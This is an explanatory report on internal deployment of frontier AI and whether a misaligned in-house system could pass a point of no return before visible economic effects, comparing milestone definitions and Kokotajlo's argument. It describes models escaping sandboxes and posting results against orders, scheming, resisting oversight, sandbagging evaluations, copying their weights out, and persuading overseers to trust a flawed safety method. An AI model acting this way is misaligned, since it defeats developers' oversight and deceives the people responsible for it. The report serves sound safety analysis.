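# Dangerous AI inside its developer before any measurable effect on the outside economy

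## What internal deployment is, and what the claim says

Internal deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by the organisation that built it. A small number of companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. The public knows these models mostly as chatbots and coding assistants, but the companies also use them in-house to write software, run experiments and help prepare the models that will replace them. Some of the models used in-house have no outside users. When METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compiled its first industry-wide risk assessment in 2026, all four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

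Some researchers think that a model can do serious harm at this stage. Chan's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay for METR, says a model could sabotage AI research, recruit human supporters, or copy its own weights off the company's hardware (weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). A more specific claim is that a misaligned system could take people past a point of no return before AI has had any measurable impact on the economy outside its developer. Nobody can test this claim until its terms are defined, and "internal deployment" has two definitions.

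### Two definitions

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as "making an AI system available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing ...". The definition follows the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, which separates deployment for the developer's own use from deployment to the public or to private customers. A "system" here means the model together with the prompts and databases that shape its behaviour. The definition also covers small specialised tools, but Stix and colleagues limit their concern to highly advanced systems with broad abilities because they think narrow in-house tools seldom threaten severe harm. They make an exception for models that monitor other models.

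Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively". They define an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure. For most concerns, they argue, the important factors are how much autonomy the developer gives the model and what controls surround it, not whether customers can also buy it. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for models that only, or almost only, the developer can use. These carry a further risk, because outsiders find it especially hard to judge what such a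 model can do, and therefore how much damage a thief could cause with a stolen copy.

The two definitions sort models differently:

| Case | Internal deployment for Stix and colleagues? | Internal deployment for Charnock and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| A model with no outside users writes training code for its successor | Yes | Yes |
| A model on public sale does the same work for its developer | No | Yes |
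| A model with no outside users answers everyday office questions and nothing more | Yes | No |
| Staff may use a finished model that has no outside users, but nobody has yet set it to work | Yes | No |
| A model on public sale answers everyday office questions for its developer | No | No |

The disagreement matters most in practice for the second row. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its research team used Codex, a coding tool the company also sells, to monitor and debug a training run for Codex itself. That work is central to AI development, but a strict reading of "exclusively" leaves it out. The third row probably describes few real cases, since a company with a model stronger than any on the market has good reason to give it to its researchers. The strict definition also fits poorly with the rest of *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which lists government partners and outside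 testers with early access among the groups that may have privileged access to an internal system.

Each definition suits one half of the claim. The definition by privileged tasks is better for judging how dangerous a system is, because the danger depends on what work the system does and what it can reach. Whether the system has affected the economy depends on whether it has customers, so the definition that includes "exclusively" fits better there. This report therefore uses two separate terms. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own system for real work, whether or not outsiders also have access. A confined system has no customers or users outside its developer.

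### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 policy statement, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. What a model can reach changes at each stage.

During research the developer trains the model, adjusting its weights over many rounds, and tests the result. The model runs on the company's computing cluster, but it should have only the tools and files that staff place in its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's frontier training environments now have no live internet access and are isolated by layers of restricted permissions, virtual machines and network boundaries. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems this way only after a break-out in July 2026, and in September a model in training still found a limited route to the internet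 through a flaw in the network settings. Researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and which the public never gets. Chan points out that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves while it is still in training.

IT之家 reports that once a model enters internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and that the company then relies more heavily on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. In 2025, Stix and colleagues described what a system would need at this stage to help build its successor. It would need to read the company's code, including secret algorithms and perhaps the code for the oversight tools. It would propose research ideas, write programs to test them, run the experiments on the cluster and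 merge successful changes into the shared codebase. A human engineer normally reviews such changes first, but the system may produce code faster than engineers can read it. Without firm boundaries, a system might also have permission to change its own weights, its successor's training or the mechanisms that oversee either.

Stix and colleagues acknowledged that no public evidence then existed about what internal systems could reach. OpenAI's later account confirms the more modest items on their list, such as internet access and code repositories. A July 2026 Transformer article, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, adds that internal models increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors. On this evidence, it is still conjecture that a developer would let a model rewrite its own weights or monitors.

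Internal deployment also varies in how much work staff delegate to the AI. Stix and colleagues describe a range from everyday queries, through work whose results a person then uses, to a "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions on whole projects. The users may be all staff, selected teams or a few executives, and may include other AI systems. Safeguards could well be weaker than in the commercial product, because restrictions often reduce capability and a company risks less damage to its reputation when only its employees see the failures.

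In external deployment, customers use the model through an app or connect their own software to it. Developers generally train this version to refuse harmful requests, and they may limit its ability to run code, browse the internet or keep a lasting memory. The model can work with the files and tools a customer provides, but this doesn't give it access to the developer's computing cluster or a role in training the next model. Release also exposes the model to public scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often make improvements when problems become visible, but they find no comparable outside accountability for internal use.

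Internal deployment usually continues after a developer releases a model, and a developer doesn't have to release every model. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of systems in-house, possibly for as long as the systems are in use.

### Misalignment and the point of no return

A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. Transformer reports a small example in which OpenAI told an unreleased model to keep its benchmark results private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. This one episode does not establish that the model had a lasting aim of its own, and the article suggests that misbehaviour is more likely to come from a model trying too hard to follow orders than from any hostile purpose.

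Stix and colleagues describe two main ways misalignment may arise. Developers may specify a goal badly, so that a mistake in the training environment directly rewards the wrong behaviour. Or a model may learn to behave well in training but fail to in the different conditions of real use. More speculatively, they suggest that a model may behave well in training for the wrong reason, for instance because good behaviour pleases the people who rate it.

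The hypothesis of instrumental convergence says that very different final goals tend to call for the same intermediate ones. A system with a research project lasting several months is more likely to finish it if it has plenty of computing power and nobody switches it off, whatever the project's subject. It doesn't have to be malicious or fear being switched off for this to be true. If the hypothesis is right, a system with a harmless-looking assignment could still come to resist oversight, and concealment would often be useful to it. Researchers call the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals scheming, and they have seen clumsy forms of it in controlled experiments. A system that schemed well inside its developer would look trustworthy, and staff tend to give wider permissions to systems they trust.

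Misuse is a separate danger, in which a well-aligned model obeys someone with bad intentions, such as an employee who directs it to attack a rival. The remedies are rules about who may use the model and for what.

The point of no return is the time after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. It may come well before the catastrophe itself. Stix and colleagues do not use the phrase, but they describe something similar, a scheming system that hides its intentions until its operators "can no longer rein it in". Suppose a system copies itself and its developer's research code to servers outside the company's control, and nobody can find the copies or shut them down. If the copies are capable enough to do catastrophic damage later, people may lose their best chance of preventing it on the day the copies are made, before there is any visible effect on the outside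 economy. If defenders can trace and reverse the escape, it is still a serious incident, but people keep the means to stop what might follow.

A decisive ability is one that would be enough to bring about a point of no return if the system or the people controlling it used it that way. A system may have such an ability for a long time without using it, or may never use it, in which case that ability does not bring about a point of no return.

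### The claim and its three readings

With these terms the claim runs as follows. A misaligned system could gain a decisive ability, and use it to take people past the point of no return, while only its developer uses the system and before AI has had any measurable impact on the outside economy. "Could" asserts a possibility and puts no number on it. The phrase about measurable impact is looser than it looks, and people who argue over the claim can easily have different things in mind. It has at least three readings:

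(a) no AI of any kind has affected the economy;

(b) this particular system has not affected it;

(c) AI has had effects, but they fall short of the level that some milestone demands.

Reading (a) is no longer true in 2026. Developers have sold access to their models for years, and building the models requires purchases that appear in someone's accounts. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $40 million. That is small compared with a national economy, but (a) is an absolute statement, so spending of that size contradicts it. We can easily dismiss the claim in this sense, but we learn nothing about the danger by doing so.

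Reading (b) can be true while the AI industry as a whole earns large sums. A company might sell one model and keep a stronger one for its own researchers. The stronger model would have no customers or revenue, and anything it contributed would reach the outside world indirectly, perhaps through improvements to the model on sale. Keeping a system internal removes the ordinary route to outside effects, which is sale to customers, but other routes remain. The system may break into another firm's computers, or its developer may buy more chips to run it. How much (b) matters therefore depends on how long developers keep their strongest systems to themselves and how far those systems can advance in that time.

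Reading (c) depends on how large an economic effect the milestone requires. If AI must double the growth rate of the world economy, the claim is easier to defend, because AI could displace workers in several occupations and earn its makers a fortune while still falling far short of that. The claim is much bolder if the milestone is the first small rise in productivity that statisticians can attribute to AI, since the danger would have to come very early. Readings (b) and (c) can also both hold. The company's commercial model may have effects too small to reach the milestone, while the stronger model, which has no customers, adds nothing that anyone outside could trace to it.

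## Milestones defined by outside effects, by capabilities and by effects inside the developer

AI milestones differ in what must happen before AI reaches them. A capability milestone requires only that a model be able to do a particular thing, so a model can reach it before anyone has used it. An internal-effect milestone requires a change inside the developer, such as faster research by staff who use the model. An external-effect milestone requires a change outside the developer, such as in economic growth, employment or the profit a company earns from its customers.

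*Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* summarises a 2023 survey by Maas, who found four ways of defining advanced AI: by its architecture, by the path that leads to it, by its impact on society, and by critical capabilities. The list has no separate category for effects inside the developer, although AI companies now use them in their safety policies. A single verb often determines which kind of milestone a definition sets, and several well-known definitions start with one kind and end with another.

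### Effects outside the developer

The best-known milestone defined by outside effects is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making foundation then called Open Philanthropy. Roughly, it means AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

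That is a very high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition underestimated how high it was. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. AI that changed those measures only as much as a world war did would fall far short of the definition.

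The verb "precipitates" leaves the date open. A system might precipitate a transition when it makes the transition inevitable, or only when people's lives have changed. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy note that the foundation's forecast concerned impact that developments in AI would have more or less "locked in". He compares this with the industrial revolution, whose eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. On this reading, the milestone resembles a point of no return. AI can reach it while the visible effects are still small, but nobody in 1810 could have confirmed that the industrial revolution's impact was guaranteed.

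Karnofsky thought the short definition left too much to judgement, so he added a longer one with three descriptions, any of which is enough. One is purely a capability milestone: AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. Another is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, if people eventually credit that technology with driving a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. This description depends on both a present ability and a judgement that historians could make only decades later. The last is technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

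Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expects that anything meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter. LessWrong's glossary entry *Transformative AI* distinguishes the term, which it says refers to effects, from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which it says refer to capabilities. This is right only about Karnofsky's short definition. His definitions can therefore be cited on either side of a disagreement about whether transformative AI must show up in economic statistics.

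Profit is a much narrower external effect. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows a contract term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. In December 2024 the technology news outlet The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, and the report relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

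The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the same term differently, saying that the systems "need to generate" those returns. Under that wording, OpenAI needs customers and many years of sales; The Decoder pointed out that the company was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029. If the systems need only the ability to generate the money, one with no customers might qualify, provided someone could show what it would earn. On the wording closest to the original documents, the $100 billion test is therefore a capability milestone measured in dollars, although people usually cite it as the clearest case of defining AGI by profit.

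The companies have since changed the arrangement twice. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. The contractual definition of AGI stayed the same, according to a joint statement from February 2026 that Willison quotes. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both infer that the AGI clause no longer applies, which is reasonable because the announced terms use calendar dates instead of the earlier milestone.

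### Abilities

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that models how quickly AI might automate its own development. The first major milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the automated coder, a system that can do all the coding work of a company trying to build AGI and so replace its entire coding staff.

A footnote describes a thought experiment in which the AI system replaces every human coder at such a company as it is today, using 5% of the company's computing power. The system qualifies if work then proceeds as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. The 5% limit excludes a system that could replace the coders only by taking over most of the company's chips. Because today's engineers already use AI assistants, a company could replace its coders with a qualifying system and find that its research went no faster than the month before, so a capability milestone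 can pass without any effect inside the company, let alone outside it.

The group's next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, adds research taste, its term for skill in setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Using 1% of the company's computing power, the system must match the research taste of a full human research staff in which everyone is as skilled as the best member. It must also qualify as an automated coder. Such a system could fully automate AI research and make the human researchers obsolete.

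A developer's own safety policy may also contain capability milestones, such as the "critical capability levels" in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. The levels for AI research mark the point at which a model's abilities could, if Google mismanaged them, "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". In an edition from February 2025, a model reached one such level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

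Part of Google's evidence comes from early warning evaluations, with alert thresholds set below the critical level to leave a margin. For AI research, Google may also treat the acceleration of its own work as evidence. Its own experience is a fair guide to what the model can do there, because it does not expect any other group to work harder at using the model for AI research. With a danger such as hacking, Google has to assume that an attacker might try harder than its testers to get results from the model.

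A large acceleration is good evidence that the model is capable, but a small one is weaker evidence that it is not, because the company might be short of chips for experiments or its staff might not yet have reorganised their work around the model.

Google conducts its full critical capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. It also examines checkpoints during development, with lighter tests where needed. If Google never intends to release a model, there is no launch to trigger the full assessment, so it takes place only if Google notices an alert or chooses to run it.

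### Effects inside the developer

Anthropic's threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration of its own AI research. At that pace, the company would make as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. A temporary speedup would not meet the threshold.

Measuring AI's effect on the speed of research inside a developer requires knowing how fast the research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe directly once everyone there uses it. Researchers' own estimates are not a reliable substitute. The AI Futures Project cites an Anthropic survey in which researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity, but also a METR study which found that people systematically overestimated how much AI assistance was helping them.

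Even accurate answers would measure each researcher's output rather than the speed of research as a whole. An engineer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish, and those experiments run on a limited supply of chips. The AI Futures Project treats this shortage as one of the main factors in how much faster research becomes after AI automates coding. Each researcher's output could therefore double while research as a whole speeds up much less.

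The advantage of an internal-effect milestone over a capability test is that it draws on months of real work, while a test covers only the tasks its designers thought of. The disadvantage is that the company learns the system was capable only after the system has spent some time changing the company.

### A threshold that combines ability and speed

OpenAI has used both kinds of evidence in one definition. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revised policy for tracking three categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, so the requirement applies even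 if OpenAI never releases the model.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework gave two alternative tests for the Critical level of self-improvement. The first, called the leading indicator, is a capability test, which a model meets if it is a superhuman research agent. The second, the lagging indicator, is a measured speed-up. OpenAI's models would have to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

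Either test is enough, so OpenAI can declare the level before its research speeds up. The lagging indicator is a backup in case the capability test fails, which could happen through sandbagging, in which a model intentionally underperforms. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the areas it was still studying. A model might sandbag in an evaluation but work well in daily use, and the faster research would then reveal its ability. If OpenAI relied on the lagging indicator alone, however, it would declare the level very late, because three months at five times the 2024 pace amount to fifteen months of progress at that pace. Research could also pass Anthropic's twofold threshold long before it reached OpenAI's fivefold one.

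This wording may change. The Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that the company had largely drafted in 2023. The reported changes concern closer monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and tougher safeguards when training scales up. They include no new definition of self-improvement, so the two tests remain the same for now.

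### Economic units without adoption

Some milestones are stated in economic terms but measure capability. Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* quotes a definition of transformative AI by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra: software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, "assuming that it is used everywhere" it would be profitable to use. With growth of about 3% a year, tenfold means about 30%. Because the definition assumes full adoption, software qualifies as soon as it could have that effect if fully adopted, even if hardly anyone has bought it. Without that assumption, this would be a remote milestone defined by outside effects.

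Kokotajlo lists Cotra's definition among uses of economic output that he rejects or would hedge with warnings. One of his objections is that technologies take years to spread. This does not apply to Cotra's definition, which assumes there is no such delay, but it does apply to definitions that require actual growth. An example is Paul Christiano's account of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo also objects that the abilities that speed up an economy may differ from those that let a system take control, and this objection does apply to Cotra's definition.

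Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy is more exact about what adoption would involve. Davidson measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it "could readily perform", weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A task counts even if no organisation has started making the engineering and workflow changes that the AI needs, as long as the changes would be profitable and organisations could finish them within a year if they made them a priority.

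He separates this from the share of tasks that AI could readily automate, which also requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it would take to replace everyone now doing the work. A very capable system that needs too much computing power to run in those numbers could meet the first standard and fail the second.

By Davidson's estimate, AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if organisations used it wherever that was profitable. World output is about $100 trillion a year, about half of it goes to labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. The figure measures the AI's capability, so it is the same whether or not anyone uses the AI.

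He considered using growth itself, for instance the time between growth of 5% and growth of 30% a year. He granted that growth is easy to measure, but objected that AI capabilities "might grow explosively" while bottlenecks held back or delayed the effect on output. He also listed drawbacks of his own choice. It will be hard to establish what share of tasks AI can perform, the economy has no fixed set of tasks, and the share depends on the price at which AI performs them.

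Other groups have done the same. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes a definition from the research institute Epoch, which covers AI that "if deployed widely" would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The AI Futures Project has a milestone for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's concrete test gives the system the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at once. It needs to be able to automate any tenth of them with half the country's AI computing power.

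### The confined-system test

Suppose a confined AI system can do all of its developer's AI research as well as the human staff can, at a similar cost, but has no customers. Whether it has reached the milestone, and who could know, depends on whether the milestone is defined by outside effects, by capabilities or by effects inside the developer.

| Milestone | Kind | Has the system reached it? | Who could know? |
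|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI | External effect | No, unless it has already made the transition inevitable | Everyone, after the transition; nobody with confidence before |
| Karnofsky's test of most jobs or half of wages | Capability | Only if its abilities extend far beyond AI research | The developer, if it tests the system on other work |
| $100 billion in profit, as The Decoder words it | External effect | No | Investors, and the public if the company is listed |
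| Ability to generate $100 billion, as Willison quotes it | Capability, in dollars | Possibly | The developer; from October 2025 a panel, after a declaration |
| Automated coder of the AI Futures Project | Capability | Yes, if it needs no more than 5% of the chips | The developer |
| Google's levels for AI research | Capability | Almost certainly | Google, and any outside experts it involves |
| Anthropic's twofold acceleration | Internal effect | Only if staff use it and research stays twice as fast | Anthropic |
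| OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement (April 2025) | Capability or internal effect | Yes if it is superhuman; otherwise only after months at five times the speed | OpenAI |
| Cotra's tenfold growth under full adoption | Capability, in economic units | Unclear | Nobody directly; the developer could estimate it |
| Davidson's 20% of cognitive tasks | Capability, in economic units | Not through AI research alone | The developer, roughly |

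The last two rows show that a milestone can fail to count this system even if it doesn't require adoption. AI research is a tiny part of the world's paid cognitive work, so a system that could do all AI research but nothing else would barely change Davidson's measure. Cotra's definition is harder to apply because its wording leaves unclear whether using the software "everywhere" includes using it to build a better successor. If it does, the successor's contribution to growth might also count, and the confined system might then qualify.

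When a milestone can be reached before any measurable effect on the outside economy, the developer is the first to know it has been reached and may be the only one. The developer also has an interest in the result, which differs from case to case. Under the terms of October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the expert panel verified AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare the milestone and Microsoft had a reason to doubt the declaration. An independent panel is a sensible way to handle that conflict. With a safety threshold, such as the one for self-improving AI, a company has a reason not to declare that it has been reached, because finding its model at the Critical level brings burdensome obligations. Yet OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had no outside referee for that threshold, and gave the review to a group of the company's own safety leaders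 and the final decision to its leadership.

### What external-effect milestones do well, and what they miss

One advantage of milestones based on outside effects is that the evidence is public and compiled mostly by people who do not work for AI companies. Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI redefine the meaning of AGI* points out that if OpenAI listed its shares, anyone could follow its progress towards the profit figure every quarter. A company can train a model to do well on a benchmark, but it can't earn $100 billion from customers who find the product useless. Sales and employment also reflect things that tests tend to leave out, such as whether a system is reliable over months and cheap enough to be worth buying. A finance ministry worried about jobs needs to know the effect on employment, and a test score is at best weak evidence of that effect.

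Forecasters can also extrapolate these measures, because they have long records. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and multiplying by about 4.1 each year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's current annual output, around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight, but it chose to forecast capabilities because, it argues, revenue trends change all the time and nobody knows what level of revenue would count as AGI.

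The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a disaster. The people who write these bonds have moved away from triggers based on the insurance industry's total losses and towards ones that are harder to dispute, such as the wind speed at a particular place. The comparison supports observable milestones with clear measurements, but it does not favour measuring effects, because wind speed is a property of the storm while the industry's losses are its effect on the economy. An equivalent of wind speed for AI would be a precise and checkable measurement of the system itself.

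An AI system kept inside its developer can reach any level of ability without bringing a milestone defined by outside effects closer. The economic figures would be the same whether the developer's best unreleased model was slightly better than its product or could run the whole research department. A large effect on the economy is strong evidence that capable AI exists, but the absence of an effect is weak evidence that it does not, because the developer may not have sold it, or customers may not yet have reorganised their work to use it. Someone who waits for growth or profit before taking precautions is relying on the developer to release its systems soon after building them.

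## The argument that danger can arrive before economic effects

Kokotajlo (2020) makes the fullest case that AI could take people past a point of no return before it speeds up the economy, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He measures economic effect by the growth of world output, now about 3% a year, and explained in a comment under the essay that by a noticeable acceleration he meant growth of something like 9% or more. Because that threshold is high, his argument mostly concerns the reading of the claim in which AI has already affected the economy, but not enough to reach the threshold.

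### The premises

Kokotajlo did not number his premises, but the argument has five:

1. If world growth accelerates, it will do so because of advances in AI capabilities, and some time after them.
2. A point of no return that AI brings about would also be an effect of AI capabilities.
3. The capabilities that speed up an economy may differ from the capabilities that lead to a point of no return.
4. Each effect follows its capability after a delay of its own.
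5. Nothing ties the two sets of capabilities, or the two delays, closely enough together to make the effects coincide.

The point of no return could therefore come before growth accelerates, perhaps years before. Kokotajlo adds that it could also come just as growth picks up, or years later. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two to coincide, and says that "variance and uncertainty are on my side".

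Uncertainty about the delays supports Kokotajlo's narrower conclusion that growth is a poor guide to how near the danger is. It does not support a prediction that danger comes first, because either event could still come first. Yet in a later review of his essay, Kokotajlo wrote that the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerates, and that most of the risk from AI lies in such scenarios. That prediction requires specific reasons to think the danger will develop quickly or the economy will respond slowly, and much of the essay lists reasons of this kind.

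### The argument as an inequality

Let t_D be the month in which AI first has the dangerous capability, and L_D the number of months from then to the point of no return. Let t_E be the month in which AI first has the economically useful capability, L_E the number of months before that capability changes the economy, and m the further time statisticians need to measure the change and publish it. The danger goes unregistered if

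t_D + L_D < t_E + L_E + m

The left side is the month of the point of no return, and the right side is the month when the economic effect first appears in the statistics. The left side minus the right side is the length of the warning, and a negative result means the statistics arrive too late. The numbers in the two cases below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these delays for AI.

| Months | Both capabilities arrive together | The useful capability arrives three years earlier |
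|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability arrives (t_D) | 0 | 0 |
| Delay to the point of no return (L_D) | 6 | 6 |
| Useful capability arrives (t_E) | 0 | −36 |
| Delay to the economic effect (L_E) | 24 | 24 |
| Measurement lag (m) | 3 | 3 |
| Month of the point of no return | 6 | 6 |
| Month in which statistics show the effect | 27 | −9 |
| Warning | None; the statistics are 21 months late | 15 months |

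If both capabilities arrive together, people pass the point of no return in month 6, and the first sign appears in the economic figures in month 27. If the useful capability arrives three years before the dangerous one, the first sign appears nine months before the dangerous capability exists. With these delays, the useful capability has to arrive more than 21 months ahead for the figures to give any warning before the point of no return. If a government takes a year to respond, the head start has to be at least 33 months, so three years is only just enough.

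The inequality assumes that both events happen. If a system never uses its dangerous capability, or its developer catches it in time, L_D has no endpoint.

One objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than ways to cause a point of no return, so some acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo answers that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks to speed up world growth. He suggests 30%, and thinks it plausible that by the time AI reached that share, it could also do enough to bring about at least one kind of point of no return.

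Tom Davidson's model can put economic effects before danger. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. If 20% is enough to move the economy, and only AI that can do everything is dangerous, the economic effects come about three years before the danger.

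Kokotajlo's 30% is a guess, and it applies to his threshold of 9% growth. A first small rise in productivity would need far less automation, so the useful capability would arrive earlier and the objection would be stronger. Someone watching for small effects is therefore more likely to be warned than someone waiting for growth to triple.

### How a confined system could become dangerous first

Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios apply to a system with no outside customers. In one, superpowers in a kind of cold war keep most of the world's best AI research off the market. The technology could speed up world growth, but nobody is allowed to buy it, so L_E lasts as long as the hoarding does. A company that keeps its best model for its own researchers does the same on a smaller scale. The lost sales make long hoarding less likely, unless the research is worth more to the company than the revenue.

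Another scenario depends on price. New AI capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and become cheaper later. To automate many jobs, a system has to cost less than the people who do them, but Kokotajlo supposes that a single system costing $1 million a day could be the power behind a political faction. In a more detailed version, a government requisitions the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price, a working year of 2,000 hours costs $20 million, which hardly any employer would pay to replace a member of staff. A system like this may be dangerous long before it is cheap enough to be useful across an economy.

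In Kokotajlo's "sonic boom" scenario, research speeds up further research. A new research tool might be good enough to raise world growth above 3%, but only after some years of adoption. By then its developers have used it to build a series of better tools, at least one of which is dangerous and quick to act. The gap between the useful capability and the dangerous one shrinks, while adoption takes as long as before. If that gap shrinks from 36 months to 12 and the other numbers in the table do not change, the economic effects appear nine months after the danger instead of 15 months before it. How quickly research can speed itself up in this way is disputed.

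L_D could also be short because a misaligned system might not need to seize anything. Kokotajlo suggests that neutralising the people who would oppose it may be enough. If its developers had used a defective safety method on it, the system would have to persuade the authorities that the method worked and that those asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already, and the system would only have to support them. A confined system would first have to persuade its own managers. That is a much smaller task than changing an economy, although the managers also have more information about the system than anyone else.

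### Testing the premises

The premise that growth follows AI capabilities is sound for the growth Kokotajlo had in mind, which was a speed-up of the whole world economy. He thought it unlikely that rival causes such as space mining, fusion power or 3D printing would produce one within twenty years. But some economic effects can come before the capability, because investors act on what they expect. Companies build data centres and share prices rise years before a system can do what its backers hope. When a critic proposed using the valuations of AI companies as a measure, Kokotajlo agreed that they would be significantly better than world output, though still not very good. Spending and share prices can therefore give an early signal, but they reflect what investors believe.

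The premise that a point of no return would also be an effect of AI capabilities is close to true by definition, but capabilities are only part of the cause. Kokotajlo allows that fairly weak AI could be enough to cause one if the company or government controlling it dismissed the risk. A model could also be dangerous at a company that lets it change its own monitoring software, but much less so at one that does not. The month t_D therefore depends on the developer's precautions as well as the model.

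Kokotajlo defends the premise about different capabilities with a dilemma. If the important skills arrive together, AI moves quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, and growth accelerates only after the danger has arrived. If they arrive separately, the skills that speed up the economy may come before or after the dangerous ones, so growth is still an unreliable warning. The second half of the dilemma is weaker, because growth would give good warning if the economically useful skills arrived years earlier, and the dilemma gives no reason to think that order less likely.

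The premise about separate delays has good historical support on the economic side, which makes a long L_E plausible. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, quoted Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's textbook on economic growth. The steam engine, the dynamo and the computer all required costly reorganisation, so the first effect of such a technology may be to lower output and employment. Christiano, however, told Kokotajlo that he expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so that companies could use AI to speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better versions appeared. If L_E falls from 24 months to 6 in the first case of the table, the silence shrinks from 21 months to 3.

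Nobody has comparable evidence for L_D. Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years and suspects that political takeovers can be faster still, but he grants that wars often take longer. His main precedent is the whole of European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The usual starting date for the industrial revolution is 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo concludes that the rest of the world passed a point of no return while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend.

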